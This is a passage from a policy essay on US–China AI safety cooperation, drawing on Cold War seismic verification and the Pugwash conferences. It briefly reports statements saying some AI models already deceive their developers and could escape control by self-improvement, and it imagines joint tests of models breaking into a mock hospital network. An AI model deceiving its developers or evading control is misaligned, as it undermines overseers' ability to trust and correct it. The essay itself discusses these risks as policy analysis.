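At the meeting, a Chinese participant asks why one American model did so well on a particular task. This is a natural question for a scientist, but the answer may be in the third column. The American replies that the team has published all it can on the subject, and the note-taker records the question. Chinese participants will have their own limits, as the test institute did in 1996, so the agenda should let either side decline to answer without giving a reason.

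During the test, a model may also get into the mock network through a flaw that the software's makers do not know about. The team should then stop that part of the exercise and report the flaw to the makers. Even if withholding it is awkward, the team should not describe the flaw to the other side until a repair is available, because hospitals in both countries may be running the same software.

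## Doing joint technical work that sceptics can check

Once scientists have settled what they may share, they can run an experiment together and publish the results. Critics can then examine the evidence as well as the participants' motives. A private American group tried this with Soviet scientists in 1986, when the two governments disagreed about whether Moscow was obeying an existing treaty.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American group that worked mainly on environmental issues and arms control, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing the previous August and wanted the United States to join a complete ban. The Reagan administration refused, arguing partly that nobody could yet be sure of detecting violations.

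Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who proposed the project, said in a 1987 talk that the first of its aims was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a ban (Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). The organisers had therefore announced their conclusion before they installed any instruments, which gave sceptics good reason to ask for the recordings.

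### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate had not approved it, but both governments said they had observed it since 1976. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismometers outside the Soviet Union. Some of their estimates exceeded the limit, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

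An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists turn the size of these waves into a magnitude, then use explosions of known size to turn the magnitude into a yield. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave this formula, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m* the magnitude:

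log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Before using the Nevada formula, analysts have to subtract a correction, *b*, from the Soviet magnitude:

log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25(*m* − *b*) − 4.95

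The United States had already had this problem with one of its own tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that an 80-kiloton American explosion under an Alaskan island in 1965 came out at 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula. Even so, the government applied no correction to Soviet tests until 1977, when it chose 0.2. Evernden and Marsh thought the right figure for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45.

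The official correction lowers a Soviet test of magnitude 6.0 to 5.8, and 1.25 × 5.8 − 4.95 = 2.30. The yield is therefore 10 to the power of 2.30, or 200 kilotons. The table shows the same calculation for other corrections and for magnitude 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached after 1976.

| Correction | Yield at magnitude 6.0 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 355 kilotons | 631 kilotons |
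| 0.2 (official) | 200 kilotons | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 130 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 97 kilotons | 173 kilotons |

Each extra 0.1 of correction cuts the estimate by a quarter. The same recording makes the smaller test a clear violation with a correction of 0.2 and puts it well within the limit with a correction of 0.45.

Even with a correction of 0.45, the larger test comes out above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh acknowledged this and suggested that the Soviets might have slightly exceeded the limit, that the true correction might be even larger, or that the formula might be a little off. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives another calculation. It combined P waves with surface waves, which the hot rock hardly affects, and put the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between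 140 and 161 kilotons, with an average of about 150. It used a correction of only 0.35, so it must have differed from Evernden and Marsh's calculation in other ways too. Both calculations suggested that the Soviets were testing up to the limit, with some scatter from measurement error.

The official figure came from a 1977 Air Force review panel, which recommended about half the correction that the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That caution made sense for military planning, but it guaranteed that some legal tests would look illegal, so the figure was a poor basis for accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

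Officials also misused the margin of error. Analysts rated the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring within the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of measuring above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour.

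### The stations in Kazakhstan

The Americans had to move fast. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall in *An appreciation* that some members of the Politburo strongly opposed letting them in, and that Evgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, urged them to come within about a month. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego sent seismologists and lent most of the first instruments, and the University of Nevada at Reno supplied more. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado oversaw the research. The team set up its first station on 9 July 1986 and had three by the end of August, between 100 and 200 kilometres from the test site.

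When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the stations to shut down for every test. A military officer flew in beforehand to seal the instruments and returned the day after. The American team then had trouble getting back to the stations, which were out of action about half the time that spring. A critic could fairly have questioned the value of a monitoring project that could not record Soviet tests.

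Cochran answered that the project was meant to show how to detect secret tests under a ban, not to measure announced ones. He added that the shutdowns gave outsiders their first formal notice of Soviet tests. His answer did not address the accusation about the 150-kiloton limit, but the stations could help assess it. P waves weaken by the same amount in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, so the scientists could record American tests in Kazakhstan, measure the loss along the route and work out the correction without recording any Soviet tests. Their early data confirmed that the waves passed more easily through the rock at the Soviet site, and Cochran found the data consistent with Soviet compliance. Other seismologists had already reached that conclusion from published records, and the project corroborated it with local measurements.

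In early September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. They chose the sizes to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled inside a large cavern, the method of cheating that worried experts most. All three stations picked up strong signals. By chance, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived about a minute before those from one of the explosions, but the explosion still stood out because of its higher frequencies (Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987)). Archambeau calculated that seismologists could detect a muffled one-kiloton test at the site across more than three million square kilometres.

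The Office of Technology Assessment printed the recording in its report the following year. It said experts still disagreed about how much high frequencies would improve monitoring, because a few stations in one region could not settle the question for the whole Soviet Union. The scientists had shown that their instruments could detect a small explosion near Semipalatinsk, but not that a nationwide network could detect every violation.

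A second agreement, in June 1987, provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site. Soviet staff would run them, both sides would receive all the data, and the stations could keep recording during Soviet weapons tests. Moscow had forbidden this at stations closer to the site, and presumably allowed it here because distant recordings revealed less about its weapons. Four of the five stations were working by September 1988.

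### How Washington reacted

The administration used visas to put pressure on the project. NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists for September 1986 to choose sites around the Nevada test site. Officials delayed the visas until the departure date had passed, then said the visitors could see the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. This was the administration's preferred way to measure yields, using a cable in a hole near the bomb that is crushed by the spreading shock wave. Moscow refused, so the visitors got seven days in the country and had to stay in California and choose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. The same thing happened in February 1987. Cochran complained that Americans had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States.

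Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the project, but NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from others in the executive branch. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations of its own in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, while a Pentagon official was complaining to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests.

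CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because it worked only if the country conducting a test announced it and let foreigners drill beside the bomb. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a wider ban. That year the American and Soviet governments both used it to measure an American test in Nevada. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation. Soviet seismologists, using the method that American officials distrusted, estimated 140 kilotons. The discrepancy was within CORRTEX's margin of error, but American officials had not allowed the Soviets such a margin.

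Washington kept the official results of that experiment secret, along with the yields of five older Soviet tests, although Moscow did not object to their release. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued unsuccessfully for the figures. The private project had given outside seismologists more to check than the official one did.

The project found support in Congress almost at once. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, Representative Edward Markey showed its first recording on the floor of the House. The House voted that day to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Negotiators dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. One month of data could not have settled the scientific argument. NRDC thought that moderates such as Les Aspin had been impressed instead by a change in the Soviet attitude to inspection.

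### What protected the project

The project had one important official approval, an export licence for its American instruments, which the Commerce Department granted in little more than a week. This gave NRDC an answer in advance to most of the charge that the project would leak technology. A Logan Act prosecution would also have been awkward, because a government department had licensed the work. Cochran kept the State Department informed throughout, and NRDC offered to hand the project over to the government.

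The administration could not cut off the money, because foundations and individuals were paying the estimated first-year cost of $2.4 million. It could deny visas to Soviet scientists, but the Soviets had promised to admit the Americans anyway. Few counterparts would accept such unequal terms. If Moscow had insisted on equal treatment, the visa dispute could have stopped the project in its first autumn.

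The universities also helped to separate the research from NRDC's politics. Jonathan Berger, who led the Scripps team with James Brune, told a reporter that he wanted to distance himself from those politics and had no "political ax to grind". He strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives beyond science but thought the experiments could be valuable anyway (Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*). By saying so, he conceded the critics' best point before they could use it against him. He was probably right about the Soviets' motives, though these could not change the seismometer readings. Gorbachev was campaigning for a test ban and sent the team a message of congratulations that July.

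It also helped that the channel produced a result Moscow disliked. In September 1987 NRDC helped a group that included three congressmen get into a radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The administration said the station breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the visitors agreed that it would if it ever went into operation. They also called the building "shoddy", which annoyed their Soviet hosts.

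### Whether it influenced the treaties of 1990

On 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, with new rules for checking both that allowed for CORRTEX and seismic measurement.

Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union are the strongest evidence of the project's influence. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey took over the American side of the work, which Congress funded through the budget of the Pentagon's research agency. The new treaty rules named three stations, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk, that the United States could use to measure Soviet tests (Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*). The stations at Arti and Obninsk had begun under NRDC's second agreement.

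American negotiators had already proposed a station at Obninsk in 1979, and the Soviets had accepted, but Washington withdrew the offer of equipment after the invasion of Afghanistan. The government also seems to have started revising its correction before the project existed. Paul Richards, a Columbia University seismologist, apparently referred to a recent revision in testimony to a House subcommittee on 6 May 1986, three weeks before NRDC signed its agreement. Censors removed the key words from the testimony, so Evernden and Marsh had to guess at them.

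The treaties fell short of what NRDC had wanted. They confirmed a limit that both countries had claimed to observe for 14 years, and the Bush administration said it would need experience with them before it considered anything stricter. The project probably affected how the United States would monitor Soviet tests, but it probably had little to do with the Senate's decision to approve the treaties, because by 1990 the Cold War was ending and the president supported them. Von Hippel and colleagues also credit the project with reviving support in Congress for a complete ban, which led to a law in 1992 restricting American tests. The House vote of 1986 supports their claim, but three of the four authors took part in these contacts, and the Soviet Union collapsed between the vote and the law.

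### Testing AI models together

American and Chinese scientists have compared rules and written papers, but they do not appear to have tested an AI model together in 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to discuss how each country regulates advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Western and Chinese authors, examines how the two countries could check each other's safety commitments. Joint testing is hard to arrange even among Americans. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not conclude it.

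The closest equivalent to a seismic recording is a test of a model that anyone can download. A sceptic can get the same file, run the same tasks and compare scores. If the two sides ran such tests together, they could also find their own version of the site correction.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory want to measure how well models break into a mock hospital network. Before testing anything new, both give the same downloadable model 40 tasks, ten times each. The Americans count 200 successes in 400 attempts and the Chinese count 140. The gap is too large to be chance, so the cause must be in the set-up. The teams compare records and find that the Chinese computers stop each attempt after half an hour and the American ones after an hour. With the same time limit, the Chinese laboratory gets 194. If each had tested only its own country's models, the Americans might have concluded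 that Chinese models were less dangerous than they are. Analysts made the same kind of mistake about Soviet bombs when they ignored the rock under Nevada.

The laboratories can let others check the result by publishing a digital fingerprint of the model file and any tasks and records their reviewers have cleared for release. Each should send its scores to a third party before seeing the other's, so that neither can adjust them to match. They should then ask a laboratory that doubts the exercise to repeat it. As a fallback, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests discussing test methods only in general terms, which would be safer but would give sceptics nothing to rerun.

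The comparison with seismology is imperfect. Rock transmits waves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, but a developer can train a model to do well on a known test, and elicitation can raise its score. AI also has no equivalent of the 150-kiloton limit, so a joint test could show that two laboratories' measurements agree, but not that either country is keeping a promise.

Private models are the hardest case because an outsider cannot repeat a test on a model that the company has changed or withdrawn, and close access might expose the company's methods. The Soviets dealt with a similar worry by having the seismometers moved further away. Testers could likewise use a private model only through the service that ordinary customers pay for, without seeing how it works inside. They would learn less, but the company would have less reason to shut them out. Chinese scientists would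 still need permission to use the American models, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists Chinese access among the questions the official dialogue has yet to address.

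## Working with scientists who answer to a rival state

Most Chinese scientists who join a dialogue or a joint test work for public institutions, and their government can stop them from taking part again. American critics made the same point about the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. Historians who have since read the Soviet files found that the critics were right about some things they couldn't prove at the time.

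### What the Soviet archives contain

The Communist Party approved each Soviet delegate to Pugwash and told the delegation what to argue. Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse quotes the directives, which reached the delegates through the Academy of Sciences. For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions. They were to press for a test ban, cite the Sputnik satellites as evidence that the world had to choose between coexistence and nuclear war, and insist that civilian reactors did not endanger health. That September, in Austria, they were to get the conference to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. In 1959 they were told to "dismantle" Western doubts that a test ban could be policed.

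Vladimir Pavlichenko, the delegation's translator, had been informing the KGB since the first conference.

The party also made quick use of the meetings at home. On 2 August 1957, less than a month after the first conference, the Central Committee took up a proposal from the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to exploit the scientists' movement to support Soviet disarmament policy. By 13 August, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing Moscow's latest plan to halt testing, which included no inspections. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars met in Moscow for a conference on banning nuclear weapons.

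Lüscher found much less evidence in the files about the delegates' informal conversations than about the sessions themselves. In those conversations, a scientist could go beyond his instructions as long as Pavlichenko wasn't listening.

### What the Soviet scientists did with their instructions

Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group until he died in 1962, also took Western ideas home, including some the party disliked. In September 1959 Leo Szilard wrote to Khrushchev and enclosed a paper defending a "balance of terror", in which both countries would keep nuclear weapons and each would know what it would lose if it attacked. Official Soviet policy was to abolish the weapons. Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee with a note that called it a "cynical price list of cities". He advised against publishing it, because Soviet editors would then have to attack Szilard, who was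 a useful contact. Khrushchev did not reply, but the party's leaders had received an American argument for deterrence that Soviet newspapers would not print. Topchiev's rude note probably made it safer for him to pass the paper on.

The Soviet scientists had to convince the party that the meetings were worth attending. When Topchiev proposed Moscow for the 1960 conference, he told the Central Committee that it would be "politically advantageous for us". The organisers publicly described the atmosphere there as "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegates wrote in their confidential report that Americans had made accusations from the first day and that Paul Doty had done so repeatedly. The delegates had a motive to exaggerate, because reporting a quarrel showed the party that they had defended its position.

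American organisers therefore could not have eliminated the propaganda by finding more cooperative Soviet delegates. The party might not let a delegate attend again if he brought home nothing it could use. A conference statement that criticised American policy and had the backing of Western scientists was about the most useful thing he could bring.

### Karlovy Vary, Venice and Ronneby

In 1964 Washington wanted NATO to create a multilateral nuclear force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several allied countries. Moscow strongly opposed it. That September, after the Pugwash conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, Pugwash's Continuing Committee told the press that one of the conference's working groups had unanimously opposed the force too.

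Bernard Feld, who led the American group, sent the conference papers to the State Department as usual. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior specialist on the Soviet Union, replied on 1 December that the conference had been a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies" and that he now doubted the value of the exercise. Herbert Scoville of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made much the same complaint. This should have worried Feld more, because Scoville's agency existed to pursue the agreements that Pugwash wanted.

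Feld told colleagues that Thompson's letter was unfair and close to paranoid. In his reply, he asked Thompson to stop judging Pugwash as part of a propaganda duel. He wrote that the Soviets might gain a little from a statement, but that this seemed "a small price to pay" for conversations with some of the best scientists in Eastern Europe. Bentley Glass, another leading member, thought officials were overestimating American support for the NATO force. Glass had a point, since that same month President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the force, and NATO never built it.

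Feld was probably right about the harm to the United States, but the harm to Pugwash was different. Thompson could not prevent the Soviets from quoting the statement, but he and his colleagues could stop listening to the scientists. Paul Rubinson, in the same book, calls Feld's argument perhaps rational but thinks it could not have persuaded officials who counted every Soviet gain as an American loss.

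The next conference was in Venice in April 1965, a month after Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam. Joseph Rotblat expected the Soviets to want a statement on the war and did not object to one himself, but he asked Feld whether it would do "too much damage to Pugwash" in the United States. Feld tried to defend American policy in Venice, but Thompson still complained that the statements criticised the United States too much and the Soviet Union not at all. He warned that unless the scientists dropped the statements or balanced them, the government would probably "not look with sympathy upon such meetings". Feld wrote to Eugene Rabinowitch that the Soviets ought to consider the trouble Americans faced when they got home. He added that the statements caused problems for Soviet scientists too, which he does not seem to have told the State Department.

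By the September 1967 conference in Ronneby, Sweden, some of the group's friends were worried too. Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, warned its leaders that Pugwash would become worthless to everybody if people saw it only as a communist front. He proposed that they speak "very frankly" to the Soviets before the next conference and confine polemics to a plenary session so that the working groups could have serious discussions. That December, Foy Kohler complained to Rabinowitch about the Ronneby statement. Kohler acknowledged that the Americans regarded it as "bacon" for the Soviets to take home, but advised them to give up the practice.

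Muller's plan would have protected the most productive sessions, but it would not have satisfied Thompson or Kohler. They objected to what the Continuing Committee published, and at Karlovy Vary the offending opinion had come from a working group. The plan needed a second rule, that anything polemical would appear only under the speaker's own name. A Soviet delegate could then have sent Moscow the text of a fierce plenary speech, and no American would have had to answer for it. Doty did something like this in 1968. His paper urged the Americans to end the war in Vietnam and the Soviets to leave Czechoslovakia, and a Soviet delegate could hardly have signed it.

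### China's long absence from Pugwash

The physicist Zhou Peiyuan represented China at the first Pugwash conference, was its only participant at the second and fourth, and led its delegation to Moscow in 1960. China then stayed away for 25 years. In Gordon Barrett's account, also in Kraft and Sachse, Chinese officials had decided that the Soviets, Americans and British dominated Pugwash and that China could not easily influence it. China was also starting to build its own bomb and falling out with Moscow. The Americans had broken with Cyrus Eaton, who had publicly supported engagement with China, to protect themselves in Washington. In 1962 Chinese officials cited that break as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

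Western scientists kept trying to meet their Chinese counterparts. In 1965 the American biophysicist Alexander Rich and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin planned a small meeting in Ghana, where Hodgkin knew the president and the Chinese ambassador. The organisers agreed not to use the Pugwash name. A coup in Ghana ended the plan in February 1966, but Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway, because the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's first nuclear test.

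In 1972 radicals in the Communist Party kept an article by Zhou on research and university teaching out of the *People's Daily*, and attacked him repeatedly after another newspaper published it. When Hodgkin sent him a personal invitation in 1977, he replied with official phrases about educational revolution and said he could not go abroad that year. Officials routinely handled his foreign letters, so he could hardly have written anything else.

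Zhou was franker in July 1979, in the canteen of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Pugwash's secretary-general, Martin Kaplan, had arranged to run into him as if by accident. Zhou took Kaplan aside, supposedly to apologise for having no time to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. Zhou said that China's return would cause great difficulties for the host country and for Pugwash, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. In the meantime, he suggested talking quietly at ordinary physics conferences.

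China returned in 1985, at a conference in Brazil, as part of a government peace campaign. Zhou came with a physicist who had worked on China's hydrogen bomb and a representative of a body with ties to the party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Zhou's speech restated Chinese nuclear policy. He was partly the government spokesman he appeared to be in the speech, but he had also risked a private conversation to keep the channel open.

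### The official posts of Chinese AI scientists

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who spoke on Senator Sanders's panel, have signed IDAIS statements. Andrew Yao helped found IDAIS. All three have ties to the Chinese state.

| Scientist | Academic position | Official or state-linked role |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | Chairs the national expert committee on AI governance; a leader of China's AI safety institute |
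| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Worked on the national committee's principles; a leader of the institute |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua units and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | A leader of the institute |

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists all three among the leaders of the institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. MIRI, an American research group that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, chose its examples to show that China is willing to cooperate, but the leadership positions are public record.

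Other participants are closer to the government. The 2025 Shanghai signers included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two staff members of a research academy under the industry ministry. Tsinghua CISS, the centre that co-hosts the Brookings talks, says in *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries.

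These ties do not show whether the scientists believe what they say about AI. The timing of their statements is better evidence. In March 2023 Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and that July he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. As far as the contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* know, Xi Jinping did not publicly mention losing control of AI until July 2026, so Zeng was not repeating his leader. But China's UN ambassador also warned the Council in 2023 about risks beyond human control, so the subject was allowed, though Zeng went much further.

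Since Xi's speech, the same warning from a Chinese scientist has become weaker evidence of independence. The two sides may also mean different things by "human control". DigiChina points to an essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, which seems to define the term broadly enough to include the preservation of human judgement and power. American safety researchers usually mean that people can correct a system or switch it off. If both sides sign a statement about "human control", the organiser should make sure the statement defines the term.

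Chinese scientists may have helped to persuade Xi, as Topchiev tried to persuade Khrushchev. After the Beijing meeting in 2024 and the Shanghai one in 2025, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on that July's World AI Conference, reports his warning that AI could escape control by improving itself. Nobody has shown that any of this led to Xi's speech. The IDAIS page mentions no similar meetings with officials in Washington, so a sceptic could say the channel looks better connected in Beijing.

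### What Chinese participants risk

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Chinese officials made similar demands of Zhou in the 1950s. Senior academics still seem able to attend meetings elsewhere, since Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, another founder of IDAIS, both went to London in April 2026.

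Limits on what these scientists say are harder to document, because people who give in to pressure seldom report it. Their government can punish them, and they have critics at home who suspect that AI safety is an American project. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by a participant in Track 2 talks, describes several of these suspicions. Some Chinese observers think Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Others worry that joint tests would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies. They also fear that a deal between the two powers would undermine China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations, or that a later Congress would use any Chinese openness against China.

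The suspicion about intelligence has some basis, since Jeannette Chu, a former export control official, defended the official talks on similar grounds. These critics can also quote any American who writes that Chinese scientists are finally accepting the American view of AI risk.

Chinese scientists therefore need to show that China benefits. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that Yao told a conference in Shanghai that the city could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. Topchiev used to reassure the Central Committee in a similar way. Yao's claim may well be true, and Americans have no reason to object to it.

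Organisers can reduce the danger to counterparts in small ways, such as asking each one privately before the meeting whether to publish their name and photograph. They should assume that officials will read any correspondence, and not press a Chinese scientist to criticise Beijing in front of colleagues. A scientist's official posts, however, are already public, so listing them beside the scientist's name does no harm and spares the Americans accusations of hiding them.

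### What the IDAIS statements ask for

The five IDAIS meetings each produced a statement.

| Meeting | Main request |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated international work on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
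| Venice, September 2024 | An international body to coordinate national safety rules and eventually help audit them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations and limits that outsiders can verify, because some models already deceive their developers |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to keep criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The London signers named the United States and China once, as countries with a particular responsibility to coordinate. They criticised neither and did not mention export controls or state-sponsored hacking. The Venice recommendations, which Gardels printed in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, do not criticise either government, nor do IDAIS's summaries of the other three statements. Gardels compares IDAIS to Pugwash, but its scientists have been more careful not to take sides. They have published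 nothing like Pugwash's Karlovy Vary statement, which supported Moscow's position on a then-current American policy.

Their requests would still affect both countries' policies. In London they asked governments to put rules on pre-release testing into "a legal compact", so that companies would be bound by more than their own promises. This is awkward for the Trump administration, which has publicly rejected guardrails. They also asked developers to be ready to delay powerful models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall such a model after its release. Delays would hurt Chinese companies most, because they publish most of the strongest downloadable models. Yao and Zhang endorsed this request anyway, which is hard to explain if they were simply speaking for Chinese industry.

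The Venice statement is easier to attack. Its signers suggested that countries might make market access depend on compliance with global safety standards, and wanted spending on independent safety research to reach a third of AI research and development spending. An American nationalist would object to letting an international body influence who may sell in the United States, and a Chinese nationalist could object just as strongly to such influence over China's market.

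The scientists have avoided offending either government partly by leaving out difficult subjects. The London statement concerns attackers outside government, although many of the most capable hackers work for states. The participants could hardly have agreed on more, but a critic may fairly call the omission convenient.

Another problem is that the official Chinese translation of the London statement differs from the English text in several places. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives both versions.

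| Passage | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| What states should do | Commit to prevention efforts | Commit to working together on prevention |
| Meaning of "non-state actors" | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities | Actors without government authorisation |
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

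The difference in numbers between the English and Chinese versions is presumably a slip. The difference in how they define a non-state actor matters more, because a private company that hacks on a government's orders could count as one under the English definition but not the Chinese one. American prosecutors have charged employees of a Chinese company with such hacking. There is no sign that anyone intended the difference in definitions, but a congressional researcher who reads Chinese could find it in an afternoon. The organiser should have someone outside the project compare the two versions before anyone signs.

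### Choosing what to publish

An organiser has four main options.

| Form | What Chinese participants can show at home | What American participants must defend |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | A private report | The secrecy |
| Organisers' summary | A public record of the topics | Their attendance, since they did not sign the text |
| Technical paper | Published research | The methods and findings |
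| Signed declaration | The signatures of eminent foreigners | Every sentence |

The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group published nothing, and this worked well for it. But publishing nothing makes the accusation of secrecy harder to answer and gives Chinese participants little to justify the trip. The two sides can partly solve this by agreeing on a short private summary that each may give its own government.

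A summary makes the organisers responsible for the wording. In April 2026 Tsinghua CISS and a Geneva mediation group published a summary of four meetings between Chinese and European experts. They described cases such as a military AI system mistaking a civilian ship for a target, acknowledged that the two sides had different priorities, and did not name any participants. But they also called China and Europe "two major forces for global peace and stability", which would suit a Chinese diplomat. A European participant could truthfully say that they had not signed the summary, but would probably prefer not to have to explain that. The organisers can reduce the problem by putting only their own names to the text. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* after consulting more than 100 experts, and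 stated in the first line that the conference secretariat had adopted the principles.

Two institutions can also sign a statement in their own names. NTI (2026) and a Chinese arms control association agreed in a joint statement on biosecurity that nobody should ever create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The statement commits the institutions but leaves individual scientists free to disagree.

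Technical papers attract less attention, which is usually an advantage, and readers can debate a list of research problems without asking whose side the writers are on. Singapore's government convened the meeting behind the first Singapore Consensus, a paper on research priorities, in April 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that representatives of leading American AI companies attended, along with people from eleven countries, including the United States and China. They contributed as individuals, and neither Washington nor Beijing was the host. In 2026 the organisers updated the paper to cover AI agents and the growth of misuse (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*).

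Signed declarations are most valuable when people don't already know that the signatories agree. In 2023 and 2024, many people did not know that leading Chinese scientists feared losing control of AI, and the signatures were good evidence that they did. Each further declaration adds less information. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, was already sceptical of the apparent consensus at such conferences. Dong also points out, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, that a safety pledge gives Washington little reassurance if outsiders cannot verify it, however sincere it is. A technical paper is now usually the better choice for a channel that can produce test results.

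Before the meeting, the organiser should settle the form of any joint statement, who will draft it and who can block it, and put all of this in the invitation. Participants who first discuss the text on the last evening, when they are short of time, will make concessions they later regret. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remembered a Pugwash conference at which the Soviets "relentlessly and skillfully" pressed their views and insisted on their own wording.

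The scientists who tested AI models on a mock hospital network could face a mild form of this problem. Suppose they have agreed to publish a technical paper, and on the last day a Chinese participant asks for a sentence saying that American chip controls hold back safety research. An American replies that the paper should then also condemn governments that shelter hackers. Including both sentences would give the paper the balance that Thompson demanded in 1965, but each delegation would go home having signed a criticism of its own government. The Americans might face an unpleasant hearing, while the Chinese might lose permission to travel, or worse. Leaving out both sentences is safer and takes nothing away from the test results. The Chinese participant can still make the point about chips in an article under his own name, and the American can publish a reply.

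## Answering a hostile inquiry

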